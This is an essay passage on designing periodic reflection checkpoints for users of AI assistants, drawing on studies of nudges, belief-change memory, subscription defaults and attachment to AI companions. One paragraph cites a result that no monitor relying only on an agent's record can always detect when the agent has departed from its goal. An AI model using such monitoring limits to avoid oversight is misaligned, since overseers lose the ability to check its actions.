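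The learning model interrupted people less often than random timing did, and people were 29% more likely to leave the app when it interrupted them. Better timing made the prompts more welcome but had little effect on total use. Compared with the ordinary week, visits to the monitored apps fell by 7% with random prompts and by 8% to 10% with the learning model. Time spent on the apps fell by similar amounts, but none of those falls was statistically significant.

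When prompts gave reasons, participants also agreed 54% more often that they should stop. The same model timed the prompts with and without reasons, so timing cannot explain the difference. Orzikulova and colleagues suggest that the reasons helped people recognise their overuse but also pushed some into leaving without much reflection. Adding reasons did not further reduce visits to the apps. A checkpoint that gave Joan a convincing reason for appearing might likewise lead her to agree that she had changed.

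A checkpoint's wording can also adapt. *MindShift* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to write messages based on what people were doing, their goals, and whether they were bored, stressed or carrying on out of inertia. In a five-week trial, 25 people accepted these messages 22.5% more often than a fixed reminder that asked why they were using the phone. Their time on the phone fell by 9.8%. However, the messages tried to persuade people to stop, and a checkpoint that did the same would no longer leave the answer to Joan.

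### The surveillance that detection requires

Time2Stop also shows that choosing a good moment can take a lot of data. The app recorded location, movement, light, nearby Bluetooth devices, Wi-Fi networks, text-message activity, and scrolling and tapping, and it sent the data to a server. Three people left the study over privacy. Even with all this data, the best starting model had an F1 score of only 67%. Both missed cases and false alarms lower this score, and a perfect model would get 100%.

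The model learned from labels that participants provided, which a drift detector would lack. In the first two weeks, participants marked moments as overuse or not overuse 75,670 times, or about 76 times per person per day. Joan couldn't provide similar labels, because she can't mark the moment when she starts to find her friends tiring if she doesn't notice it.

False alarms would be common too. Suppose that, in a given month, 20 of 1,000 users have changed in a way they would want to review. A detector that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the others would send 16 useful prompts and 98 mistaken ones. About one prompt in seven would be useful, which is still a better use of attention than prompting all 1,000 users, when only one in 50 would be. But the detector's prompts would tell 98 people that they had changed when they hadn't, and some of them might believe it. A calendar checkpoint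 avoids this problem because it doesn't imply that anything is wrong.

Counting sessions would be much less intrusive, and the survey by Milton and colleagues suggests that frequency and growth are reasonable measures. But a count would miss the change in Joan's use. She opened the assistant four times a day in January and still does in December, but for different purposes. To detect that, the operator would have to sort her conversations by topic and track how often she mentioned her friends and in what tone. China's rule on dependent users already requires providers to look for signs of dependence, which is hard to do without some monitoring of this kind.

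Even complete access to Joan's conversations might not be enough. Two users might both stop mentioning their friends. One may have stopped seeing them, while the other sees them so often that she no longer needs to talk about them with an AI. Their chat logs could be identical. Li and colleagues prove a similar limit for AI agents. If two runs leave the same record but only one has departed from its goal, no monitor using only that record can classify both correctly. In Joan's case, the operator could look for outside information in her messages and location, or ask her.

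This favours the calendar date, which lets Joan notice changes herself. The operator could also count her sessions, which it already needs to do to run the service, and bring the next checkpoint forward if her use rises sharply. If she wanted more, she could name a topic in January, such as her friends, and ask the assistant to bring the checkpoint forward when the way she talks about it changes. The assistant would then report only on that topic, but it would still have to process every conversation to find the relevant ones.

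## Deciding what to ask and what to show

The simplest checkpoint would ask Joan, "Have you changed since January?" She wouldn't have to write a note for the operator to store, but she would have to remember what she used to think, and people are bad at this when their views have changed.

### Why memory is a poor baseline

People who expect to stay the same have little reason to keep a record. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked 2,717 adults to rate the importance of ten values, including success, security and hedonism. Some then rated them again as they would have ten years earlier, and the others as they expected to ten years later. The researchers compared the changes people predicted with the changes reported by people ten years older, such as 30-year-olds' predictions with 40-year-olds' reports. At every age, people predicted less change than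 the older group reported. The gap narrowed with age but remained among people over 50.

Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study relied on people's memories of themselves instead of measuring how much they had changed. If the 40-year-olds exaggerated their past changes, the 30-year-olds' predictions might have been right. Quoidbach and colleagues had a partial answer, for personality but not values, from a survey that had measured the personalities of 3,808 other adults twice, about ten years apart. The agreement between the two measurements was 0.52, where a higher number means less change. In their own study, the agreement was 0.51 between people's present and remembered personalities, and 0.65 between their present and predicted ones. People seemed to remember about the right amount of change but to predict too little. The two studies used different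 questionnaires, so this comparison is approximate.

This illusion would affect Joan most in January, when she has to decide whether a note is worth writing. She will probably expect to want the same things in December, so the operator should ask for the note at the start instead of waiting for her to see a need for it.

By December she may well sense that she has changed, but she may not remember what she used to think. Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, recruited 128 students who had firm views on whether spanking is an effective way to discipline children. Seven to eleven weeks after stating their views, the students read a text that argued for one side. The researchers scored their answers from 1 to 9, with low numbers meaning a firm hold on their original view. Students whose text contradicted them moved from 2.23 to 4.02 on average, a change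 of 1.79 points. When asked to repeat their original answer, they put it at 3.58, so they remembered a change of only 0.44. In a second experiment with 117 students, the equivalent group moved by 1.74 points and again remembered 0.44.

Only part of this error came from the change of view. Students who read a text they already agreed with also remembered their original views as about 0.4 points milder than they had been. The error was roughly three times as large among students whose text contradicted their views. Students who remembered the text better were no better at recalling their old answers.

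Wolfe and Williams describe the psychologist Michael Ross's explanation that people start from what they think now and ask themselves whether they are likely to have changed. If they assume they haven't, they conclude that they used to think the same. This could also explain why people in the personality study remembered so much change, since most of us expect to change over ten years but may not expect to over ten weeks.

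The pattern also appears in reports of everyday experience. In *Productivity and stress recollection inaccuracy*, people's recollections of their earlier work and stress ratings were closer to their current ratings than to the original ones. But memories don't always shift towards how people feel now. *Self-serving biases shape the relationship between future thinking and remembering of elections* reports that, after the US presidential election, Harris voters remembered being more optimistic about the result than they had been, and Trump voters remembered being more pessimistic. The researchers suggest that these false memories helped people make sense of how they felt afterwards. A designer therefore can't correct Joan's memory by assuming it is always wrong in the same direction.

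### Defending answers that they never gave

People can also fail to recognise their own answers moments after giving them. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a park and asked how far they agreed with 12 moral statements. They then asked each person to read out and explain three of their answers. By then, the researchers had used a glued slip of paper to reverse two of the statements. A person who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted.

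People often fail to notice when their own answers have been changed, which is called choice blindness. In one study, researchers secretly reversed some of people's answers to moral questions. People corrected 47% of the altered answers, either at the time or when the researchers explained the trick, and 69% accepted at least one reversal. Many of them argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said. Those who believed they held strong moral opinions were no more likely to notice. Nearly a third of the reversals went uncorrected even when someone had chosen the most extreme answer on the scale.

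People might be more suspicious of a checkpoint on a screen than of one on paper. *Depolarizing American voters* describes two experiments that secretly altered people's answers about politics. Participants corrected 12% of the alterations in the experiment on paper and 41% in the one on a computer. The researchers suggest that people rarely expect ink on paper to change but know that computers malfunction. The experiments also differed in other ways, and participants left most of the altered answers uncorrected even on a computer.

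Choice blindness means that people can fluently explain views they don't hold, so a fluent explanation from Joan would be weak evidence that she had thought about her year. She also might not notice if the record itself were wrong. In *Verification of past beliefs influences current beliefs*, Wolfe, Williams and colleagues (2024) showed some people the opposite of what they had earlier said about gun control, and 80% of them confirmed it as their own view. Joan should therefore keep her own copy of the January note.

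The false record did not affect the beliefs those people later reported, but in another experiment a true record did. People read a text that contradicted their beliefs about violence on television. Some then confirmed their beliefs from several weeks earlier before stating their current view. Their answers were closer to their old beliefs than those of people who had not done so. If Joan read her January note first, it could similarly pull her December answer towards January and make her seem to have changed less than she had. She should therefore answer before seeing the note.

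If Joan answers first, she may feel she has to defend her answer. She should be able to revise it after reading the note, and the record should keep both versions.

### Comparing with January as well as last month

Each month, Joan could compare her answers with those she gave in January or with those from the last checkpoint. Comparing with the last checkpoint can miss slow change, though it may seem fairer because last month's answers describe a life more like her present one. Suppose Joan rates the importance of seeing her friends at 80 out of 100 in January, and her rating then falls by 3 points a month. If she ignores differences smaller than 5, she would dismiss the drop every month.

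| Checkpoint | Rating | Fall since last month | Fall since January |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 77 | 3 | 3 |
| March | 74 | 3 | 6 |
| July | 62 | 3 | 18 |
| December | 47 | 3 | 33 |
| The next January | 44 | 3 | 36 |

If she compares each rating with the previous one, she never notices the decline, even though it reaches 36 points in a year. She notices it in March if she compares each rating with the original instead. Real ratings would also fluctuate for no particular reason, so a 6-point fall in March might mean very little, but an 18-point fall by July would be harder to dismiss.

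The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined an extreme case in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994). A man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. The device has 1,001 settings, from 0 to 1,000, and he can't feel any difference between one setting and the next. Once a week he may raise it by one setting in return for $10,000, but he may never lower it. Each week he seems to have a good reason to take the money. Yet if he keeps going, he will be in so much pain that he would gladly give up his fortune to be back at 0.

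Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005) argue in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* that the case as Quinn described it is impossible. If the person wrote down how every setting felt, from "no discomfort" at the bottom to agony at the top, some neighbouring descriptions would have to differ. The difference might be as small as slight discomfort occurring 18% of the time at one setting and 19% at the next. They add that the person could miss the difference by always remembering the previous setting as feeling like the present one. The students made a similar error about their old beliefs, and a written record would help in both cases.

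Voorhoeve and Binmore also consider a version in which the person knows that each step hurts slightly more. People often simplify a choice by ignoring any respect in which the options are similar. Neighbouring settings are similar in pain but not in money, so people decide on the money every time. When they compare the first setting with the last, the difference in pain is too large to ignore, and they decide on that instead. Voorhoeve and Binmore cite experiments in which the psychologist Amos Tversky got people to make inconsistent choices of this kind. They argue that rational people would revise their preferences once they saw where the small steps had led.

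Joan could make the same mistake at a monthly checkpoint. The assistant's convenience is obvious every month, while the contact she has lost with her friends since the month before seems too small to matter. A comparison with January would show her the whole loss. She is better off than the self-torturer because she can still ring her friends. But he dislikes pain as much at the end as at the beginning, while Joan may have stopped minding the loss. She can't tell from a record whether she should mind it.

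### Which values to hold on to

Joan's January note is useful for detecting change, but it may not always be the right guide for her. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon*, calls this the Anchoring Problem. An AI adviser that tries to help people live by their own values could "drop anchor" and keep to the values a person started with, but this could trap people in values they had outgrown. It could instead "chase the horizon" and adopt whatever the person values now, but then it could endorse a passing mood or an excuse.

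Lang imagines an adviser with two models of its user, one of the person they are and one of the person they want to be. It gives whatever advice it expects to narrow the gap. Suppose a lapsed vegetarian asks whether to eat the meat that a generous host has offered. The adviser brings up their wish to give up meat, and they reply that they don't recognise this description of themselves. Lang gives three possible explanations:

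- The adviser's models were wrong about the person.
- The person's values have really changed.
- The person still holds the value but disowns it because it is hard to live up to.

If the person says they "never" held the value, the models were probably wrong, and if they say they "no longer" hold it, they have probably changed. But someone making excuses could say either and might believe it. Lang accepts that an excuse can sound almost exactly like a real change of mind.

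His answer is "co-reasoning", a continuing discussion in which the adviser and the user must each justify their claims. The adviser can't veto a new value, but it should not update its models without a reason. It should ask for more justification when a change is large, sudden and poorly explained, and less when the change is minor and the reasons are clear.

This makes sense for someone who abandons vegetarianism over dinner, but it could miss gradual drift. Joan's rating falls by only 3 points a month, so each change would get the lightest scrutiny. For co-reasoning to help her, the adviser would have to ask about the 33-point fall since January, not just the 3 points since November. An adviser that decides when Joan has justified herself also has considerable power over her, which it could use in a biased way.

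A checkpoint can avoid much of this problem because it doesn't have to choose one set of values to base its advice to Joan on. It can keep the January note unchanged, add later notes with their dates, and show her the first and the latest side by side. If Joan decides in June that the January note no longer reflects her values, she can write a new one that explains why. The old note should stay visible, because if each new note replaced the last, a user who rewrote hers every month would only ever see one month's change.

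### What a question adds to a pause

A checkpoint with a question also makes the user stop, so any effect could come from the pause alone. The app one sec makes it possible to separate the effects of the question and the pause. People install it to interrupt themselves when they open distracting apps. It makes them wait briefly, shows a message asking them to deliberate, and gives them a button to cancel opening the app.

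*Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (2023) reports on 280 people who used the app for six weeks. On average, they gave up 36% of their attempts to open an app after one sec intervened. The researchers then tested one sec's three features separately in an online experiment where 500 people could watch real social media clips. The option to dismiss the clip reduced viewing the most. The delay also reduced it, but the message did not.

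This is a reason to doubt that a thoughtful sentence on a screen will make people think. The button probably worked because it made not watching as easy as watching, whereas OpenAI's break reminder didn't make taking a break as easy as continuing. But the message was about a video that people would soon forget. A question about Joan's friends, followed by her own words from January, might affect her more, though the experiment gives no evidence that it would.

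The app's effect also changes with long use. Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024) found that people tried to open the apps less often over time, but continued past the pause in a larger share of their attempts. The researchers interpret this as more intentional use, since people who open an app less often may have a better reason when they do. Some people may also have learned to sit through the pause.

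A general warning that AI can influence people would probably do little for Joan, as the disclaimer did little in Mor Naaman's writing experiments. It would not tell her whether her own views had changed, or in what direction.

### How the choice of questions steers the answer

A longer conversation can change what people want, and its effect depends on the questions. In *Evaluating Behavioral Interventions at Scale with AI* (Chopra, Haaland and colleagues, 2026), an AI interviewed 2,719 social media users in the United States and United Kingdom for about 14 minutes each. A control group talked about their daily routines, and the other participants had one of three conversations about their social media use.

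Two of these conversations used motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out people's own reasons for changing. In both, the AI asked people to rate from 0 to 10 how important it was to them to use social media less. If they said 5, it asked why they had not chosen a lower number, which invited them to argue for cutting down. In the "change talk" version, the AI kept steering people towards such arguments. In the "decisional balance" version, it also asked why they had not chosen a higher number, and gave the benefits of social media as much attention as the drawbacks. In the third conversation, "direct persuasion", the AI presented research on the harms of social media, argued with people's objections and pressed them to commit to a plan.

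The table shows how each group differed from the control group.

| Conversation | Motivation to cut down, straight afterwards | Motivation after two weeks | Reported daily use after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change talk | 0.52 standard deviations higher | 0.15 higher | 11 to 12 minutes less |
| Decisional balance | 0.21 higher | 0.07 higher, not statistically significant | 11 to 12 minutes less |
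| Direct persuasion | 0.43 higher | 0.16 higher | 24 minutes less |

The two smaller reductions in use were only weakly significant. People reported their own use, but their reports correlated strongly with phone screenshots that some of them provided. Change talk was also the only conversation that significantly raised what people would pay for an app that limits social media use, by $0.82 over the control group's average of $3.00.

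Change talk and direct persuasion would be the obvious choices for getting people to use social media less, but a checkpoint has a different aim. The interviews were similar in length and structure, yet motivation rose less than half as much when the AI also asked for reasons not to change. People whose year had been the same could therefore leave a checkpoint with quite different intentions, depending on which reasons they were asked for. Joan's checkpoint should give her as much chance to explain why the present arrangement suits her as to say what is wrong with it.

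Even decisional balance favored cutting down, because it ended by helping people plan how to do it. That was easier to justify for these participants than it would be for Joan, who has never said that she wants to use her assistant less. The participants spent an average of 190 minutes a day on social media but said their ideal was 104, and 82% spent more time than their own ideal.

Direct persuasion reduced use the most, although it motivated people slightly less than change talk. Chopra and colleagues think this is because the AI focused on concrete plans, and people in this group were the most likely to use app blockers or change their phone settings. It also irritated people more than the other conversations. A checkpoint could help Joan make a concrete plan without pressuring her, by waiting until she has decided that she wants a change and then asking what exactly she wants to do differently.

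### A sample record for Joan

Lang's advice on how an AI should learn a person's values is also useful for designing a record. He recommends combining what people say about themselves with data on what they do, because people can be mistaken about themselves and data can be misread. Joan's record could therefore contain a short note and a few facts. In January, she might write:

> When something goes wrong, I talk to Ruth or Dan, and I want to keep doing that. I mostly read history, and I like finding the books myself. I wouldn't mind seeing less of Ruth and Dan if I had made new friends, but I would if I had just stopped making the effort.

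The last two sentences may be the most useful, because in them Joan has said in advance which reasons for a change she would accept. They can help her tell a change she might welcome from one she was worried about, so that a fall in the number of meetings doesn't automatically count as a failure.

The rest of the record is a table that she fills in at each checkpoint. By December, it might look like this.

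| | January | December |
|---|---|---|
| Company: times she saw a friend in the past four weeks | 7 | 2 |
| Company: how much seeing friends matters to her, out of 100 | 80 | 47 |
| Advice: whom she told first about her last five problems | Friends 4, assistant 1 | Friends 1, assistant 4 |
| Reading: her last five books | 4 on history, all 5 found by herself | 1 on history, 4 recommended by the assistant |
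| Use of the assistant | 4 sessions a day, 40 minutes each | 4 sessions a day, 40 minutes each |

The operator could fill in the last row, which shows no change. Joan supplies everything else, so nobody has to search her conversations for mentions of her friends. Most of her entries are simple facts because she is more likely to get these right. Quoidbach and colleagues also asked about simple facts, because people may misremember their past attitudes. They asked 7,130 adults about things like their favourite food, favourite hobby and best friend's name, and whether each had been different ten years earlier or would be different ten years later. People again expected fewer changes than their elders reported.

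The table sets no target and gives no score. Zhu, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Designing KRIYA*, interviewed 18 college students as they tried an AI companion that discusses a person's step counts and sleep. The companion let them choose a comfortable range instead of a single goal, and when a figure fell outside the range, it suggested possible reasons. The students found reflection supportive or pressuring depending on how the companion framed it emotionally. They looked at invented data in a one-hour session, so their reactions may not predict how Joan would feel about a record of her own friendships. Still, the table could easily avoid marking her two meetings with friends in red.

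### Five questions and what they are for

Joan answers the first three questions before the January note and figures appear.

1. **"How many times did you see friends in the past four weeks, and how much does seeing them matter to you, from 0 to 100?"** This covers company. It asks separately about what she does and what she cares about, because either can change without the other. If she saw her friends twice but still rated them at 80, she might have had a busy month. If she saw them seven times and rated them at 47, the count alone would have hidden a change.

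2. **"Think of the last five things that worried you. Whom did you tell first, and why?"** This covers advice. It asks about particular occasions because "Do you rely on the assistant too much?" would suggest an answer. Her reasons may also show whether she preferred the assistant's advice or just found it easier to reach at midnight.

3. **"What were the last five books you read, and how did you find each one?"** This covers reading, and asks how her tastes are developing as well as what they are. Joan might love all five books and still be surprised that she found only one of them herself.

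4. **"Here is what you wrote in January. If anything is different now, what explains it?"** This asks about the whole change since the start. The screen could offer Lang's three explanations in plain words: "I never quite meant that", "I see it differently now" and "I still want that, but I haven't been doing it". Joan could also ignore them and write her own.

5. **"What is better about the way things are now, and what is worse?"** This asks for reasons on both sides before she decides anything. The order of "better" and "worse" should alternate from month to month, in case people put more thought into whichever comes first. It also leaves room for things the record doesn't cover, such as her greater patience with her mother.

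Suppose Joan explains in December that Ruth moved abroad in May and Dan now works nights. The fall from seven meetings to two then has little to do with the assistant, although she may still want to do something about it. If she writes instead that talking to the assistant was "just easier", that is the reason she said in January she would mind. She still doesn't have to change course. She may now think she was too hard on herself in January, and she can say so in a new note.

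People can convincingly explain answers they never gave, so Joan should check her explanation against the facts where she can. If she says her friends have been too busy to see her, she could look through her messages to see who cancelled. The operator should not grade her explanation, because rewarding good reasons would mostly teach people to write them.

She should then have the chance to revise her rating. Chopra and colleagues did something similar when measuring what people would pay for the app that limits social media use. They showed each person the price their choices implied and let them reconsider, and 22% changed their answers, nearly all downwards. If Joan raises her 47 to 60 after reading the note, the record should keep both numbers, since nobody can tell whether the note reminded her of something she still cares about or made her feel she ought to care.

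The first three questions should keep the same wording all year, because otherwise a difference between Joan's January and December answers might come only from the wording. This limits how much a designer can vary the checkpoint to keep her attention. The operator could instead rotate the topics, asking about company one month, advice the next and reading the month after. Joan would then see each topic four times a year, and a rating that fell by 3 points a month would be 9 points lower each time she was asked again.

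## Deciding what follows from an answer or from silence

After Joan answers the questions, the screen has to offer her options for acting on her answers. It also needs a rule for the months when she closes it without answering. If most users skip the questions, that rule will affect more people than the options will.

### What each action can undo

Joan and the assistant have both changed over a year of use. The assistant has built up a memory of her and learned which books to suggest. The actions a checkpoint can offer affect these changes very differently.

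| Action | What changes in the service | What could change in Joan |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | Nothing | Any drift continues |
| Use it less | A daily limit takes effect | She has free time, and her habits may slowly shift |
| Clear memory or personalisation | The assistant loses what it has learned about her | Nothing directly |
| Reset the reading suggestions | The recommender starts again | Nothing directly, and her present tastes will soon retrain it |
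| Restore earlier settings | January's features return, if the operator kept them | Nothing directly |
| Speak to a person | Nothing | She hears another view, and may revive a friendship |

A button labelled "Go back to January" would be misleading, because clearing the memory, resetting the suggestions and restoring earlier settings can undo changes in the service but not in Joan. A daily limit gives her free evenings and a call to Dan may remind her what she used to enjoy, but the rest of the change in her would take weeks to undo, and she would have to do it herself.

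Sometimes even the service cannot restore an earlier version of an assistant. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) traces the history of GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024 and kept changing while people used it. OpenAI withdrew the latest version from its developer interface in February 2026. By August, the newest fixed copy that developers could choose dated from November 2024. An operator can restore Joan's January assistant only if it has kept the model as well as her settings.

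Clearing the assistant's memory could also delete the history that would show Joan how she has changed. The operator should therefore store her note and table of answers separately, so she can clear the memory without losing her own record.

### Three defaults and 900 silent users

If use continues by default, a person who ignores the checkpoint keeps the assistant as it was. If use lapses by default, the assistant stops after a set date unless the person has chosen to keep it. If an answer is required, the question stays on the screen and the conversation can't begin until the person responds.

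Suppose an operator shows a checkpoint to 1,000 users and 100 answer. Seventy choose to carry on, and 30 to change something.

| Default | Carrying on as before | Using it differently | Without the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use continues | 970 | 30 | 0 |
| Use lapses | 70 | 30 | 900 |
| Use waits | 70 | 30 | 900, until they answer |

With the same 100 answers, either 97% or 7% of users carry on as before, depending only on the default. Either way, the operator has learned nothing about what the other 900 want. Some may be content, some may have missed the screen, and some may have stopped using the assistant weeks ago. If the operator announced that 97% of its users had chosen to continue, it would be counting 900 people who had not answered.

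Waiting doesn't treat silence as an answer, but it may get people to respond without reflecting, since those who opened the assistant to talk to it won't stay silent for long. If 800 of the 900 came back within a week and all pressed "Carry on", the response rate would rise from 10% to 90%, but perhaps none of them would have thought about their year. Similarly, people ignored consent pop-ups less when these blocked the page, but accepted just as often.

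### Subscriptions that end unless people act

Payment card replacements provide a large natural experiment on what happens when a default is reversed. A subscription normally renews if the subscriber does nothing. After a card expires or is lost, the subscriber usually has to give each service the new card's details, so doing nothing ends the subscription instead.

*Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) follows about 635,000 subscriptions to ten services, using records from a large US card network. In an ordinary month, the share of the original subscribers who remained fell by an average of 2 percentage points. Around a card replacement, it fell by 8 points a month for two months. The same cardholders soon went back to buying as many groceries as before, so a general disruption to their spending doesn't explain the drop.

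In one of the study's models, people stay subscribed because they aren't paying attention. They consider whether to keep a service in an estimated 18% of months, or about once every five or six months. For one of the ten services, they do so only once every 22 months. This inattention raises the services' revenue by an average of 87% over what it would be if subscribers were fully attentive. In a second model, where people stay because cancelling takes effort, the increase is 120%. In both models, making people choose every six months would remove a little under half of the extra revenue, assuming the same people still signed up.

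But a card replacement both prompts people to decide and ends the subscriptions of those who don't. Einav and colleagues assume in the first model that everyone is attentive in that month, but some people may have let their subscriptions lapse without thinking, just as they had renewed them. Only about 20% of those who left a service for two months or more, for whatever reason, returned within the 25 months of data. That suggests most did not miss it badly, although signing up again also takes effort.

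Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, randomised the default. In 2018 they offered trial subscriptions to 1.4 million readers of a European newspaper. Some trials became paid subscriptions unless the reader cancelled, and others ended unless the reader renewed with one click.

Fewer than three readers in 1,000 subscribed during the trial weeks, and offering automatic renewal cut the number who did by 35%. For several months after the trials, readers offered automatic renewal spent more days subscribed than those who weren't, at first 20% to 38% more, even though the subscribers it retained hardly used the site. After about a year, they spent fewer days subscribed. Over the whole period, offering automatic renewal reduced the number of readers who ever subscribed by 23%.

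From these results, Miller and colleagues estimate that 35% to 55% of readers cancel when they want to. Each month, the others have an 81% to 85% chance of failing to cancel a subscription they no longer want. At that rate, between 28% and 38% of them would still be paying six months later. The researchers also estimate that more than four-fifths of these slow cancellers know they are slow to cancel, which would explain why so many avoided the renewing trial.

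An operator could draw on what people know about themselves by asking them in January which default they want for the year. Joan may well know that she ignores screens, but she is less likely to foresee that she will want different things by December. The default she chooses could protect her from forgetting, but she would choose it without knowing what she might forget to reconsider.

In his *Discussion* of the card study, Strulov-Shlain agrees that many subscribers would not sign up again if their subscription suddenly ended. He adds that the right remedy depends on why they don't cancel. If Joan keeps forgetting to review her use, a reminder may be enough. If the settings are hard to find, the operator can simplify them. If she carries on because she now prefers the assistant to her friends, neither remedy will make a difference.

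### Pauses between episodes and between biscuits

Netflix's autoplay starts the next episode after five seconds unless the viewer does something, while with autoplay off the viewer has to press a button. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) compared 38 US users who turned autoplay off for 10 to 17 days with 38 who left it on. Those who turned it off watched 21 fewer minutes a day relative to the other group, and their sessions were 17.6 minutes shorter, although the gap between episodes grew by only about 24 seconds. One of them said that pressing the button made them notice they were on their third episode.

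Before the experiment, 95% of participants felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix, so this feeling was a poor guide to how much the default affected them. Afterwards, about half of those who had turned autoplay off planned to turn it back on, and about a third planned to leave it off. Several missed the convenience, and one said, "I like putting things back like they were".

Apart from that last reason, these decisions look more like reconsideration than a click on a screen does, because people had tried both arrangements and came to different conclusions. Joan's checkpoint could similarly switch off her reading suggestions for two weeks, if she agrees, and then ask whether she wants them back.

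Dividing something into portions also creates places to stop. Newswise, a press-release service, describes experiments that the marketing researchers Amar Cheema and Dilip Soman published in 2008. In one, they gave each participant a box of 24 cookies. People whose cookies were individually wrapped took an average of 24 days to finish them, compared with six days for everyone else. In a gambling study, students with $100 of pretend money in ten envelopes tended to spend less than students with one envelope, sometimes half as much. Cheema warned that people get used to small packs and may start opening several at a time.

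According to Cheema, small portions help when people are trying to control what they consume. But Holden and Zlatevska (2015) found nearly the opposite in *The partitioning paradox*. In their replication and their meta-analysis, diet-conscious people ate more when the food came in several small portions, while other people ate less by a similar amount. Perhaps a small packet feels harmless to someone on a diet, so they open another. An assistant that ended every conversation after 20 minutes could have the same effect on someone who wants to cut down, because each new session would seem short.

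Joan already uses the AI in separate sessions and returns a few hours after each one. She stops and starts again so easily that another break would probably change little unless it came with a question about the whole year.

### When a companion disappears

Losing an AI companion can cause some people grief that a lapsed newspaper subscription would not. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. It restored GPT-4o within days, after users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 of the posts in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to the model, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. One user, who called their assistant Hugh, wrote, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye".

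The posts came from 381 accounts, and people who didn't mind the change had little reason to use the hashtag, so the figures can't show how common such grief was. But similar reactions had occurred before. Lai describes research on the closure of Soulmate, a companion app, whose users spoke of deletion, departure or death. Some tried to recreate their companion on another service. When Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, users reacted as though their companion had died.

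A copy of an AI companion may not comfort its user. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions, all classified by software as probably written by teenagers. One user had moved old conversations into another account to continue with the same characters. Another said that a companion recreated on a different service would not feel like the one they had known.

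One person in the same study kept renewing a paid plan because "losing access felt unbearable". Renewing was an active decision, so a study of card replacements would count this person as a subscriber who wanted to stay. But the person may have renewed without weighing how the companion was affecting their life, since fear of losing it might produce the same answer whatever the effects. If users lose access by default when they don't answer, more of them may answer, but the answers from the most attached users will be hard to trust.

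Some attached users want to leave. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, sorted posts from two Reddit communities, one about the dangers of AI and one about chatbot addiction. About 13% of the posts were mainly about relapse, recovery and support. People who are trying to stop could be relieved to have things lapse and tempted by a button that brings everything back.

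### How far the subscription evidence carries

Forced renewal works best on things that people have stopped using or never think about. The newspaper's accidental subscribers hardly read it, but Joan opens her assistant four times a day. If the assistant lapsed on a Sunday morning, she would notice before lunch and probably switch it back on.

A forced decision also corrects a different problem from Joan's. Einav and colleagues model people who keep paying for a service after it has become worth less to them than it costs, whereas Joan's assistant has become worth more to her. A forced decision helps her if she has merely failed to act on what she wants now. If the year has changed what she wants, she will renew.

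A subscriber who returns to a newspaper also gets the same newspaper, and loses little by missing a week. But an AI companion may seem like a stranger after an update or a loss of memory. A user could lose an AI adviser in the middle of a divorce or medical treatment, having told nobody else the details. Even a short lapse could then do harm that no card study would detect.

Letting use continue indefinitely also has drawbacks. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) argues that relationships with AI companions lack natural endpoints, and that no widely accepted design principles require companions to have built-in ways to disengage. Friends move away and courses of therapy finish, but an assistant can be available every night for years. Someone has to create occasions for stopping, which can be done without taking away the whole assistant.

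The subscription studies most strongly support a lapse for background features that stay on because nobody thinks about them, such as Joan's reading suggestions. They support ending her conversations much less strongly.

### Partial lapses, warnings and restorable memory

In a partial lapse, silence switches off one feature and leaves the rest on. If Joan ignored her checkpoint, the assistant could stop suggesting books and sending notifications but still reply whenever she opened it. She would then have to look for her next book herself, much as the Netflix viewers had to start the next episode themselves.

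Whether to pause memory is harder to decide. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiment, the assistant that remembered earlier conversations led users to disclose personal information faster than the others did, which is a reason to pause memory when someone may be drifting. But the users Namvarpour and colleagues studied were upset when companions forgot them, and one described repeatedly reminding a character of things it kept forgetting. An attached user could experience a memory pause as losing the companion, so memory should be paused only if the user chooses.

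People need a warning before anything lapses. The newspaper emailed its trial subscribers about five days before the trial ended, with a link for renewing in one click, and followed up with several more emails. If an operator sent three warnings, and each drew an answer from a third of the people who were still silent, the 900 in the example would fall to 267. Some would have lost interest long ago. Others might be in hospital, or avoiding a question they find painful, and the operator couldn't tell them apart by their silence.

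A warning also gives people time to save conversations or say goodbye, but it may not settle their objections. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Wu found that the people campaigning to keep the model also questioned whether its replacement was adequate and whether OpenAI's decisions were reasonable.

Restorable memory would make a lapse less drastic. The operator could, for example, keep Joan's conversations and settings for 90 days and restore them if she asked. However, *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of AI companion communities, found that people could get stuck trying to fix their companion for long periods when they thought the platform had caused a change and that it could be undone. People found closure more easily when they had ended the relationship themselves and the ending was clearly final.

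The pause screen should therefore show what has stopped, how long the operator will keep the data, and the single step that restores everything. A separate option should let people end the relationship for good, after a last conversation if they want one. Even after a full lapse, a page should still direct anyone in distress to human help.

Who chose the lapse may also matter. In Lai's analysis, 27.7% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were not significantly more likely to use the language of grief or betrayal. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that giving people a choice could make a lapse feel fairer without making the loss hurt less.

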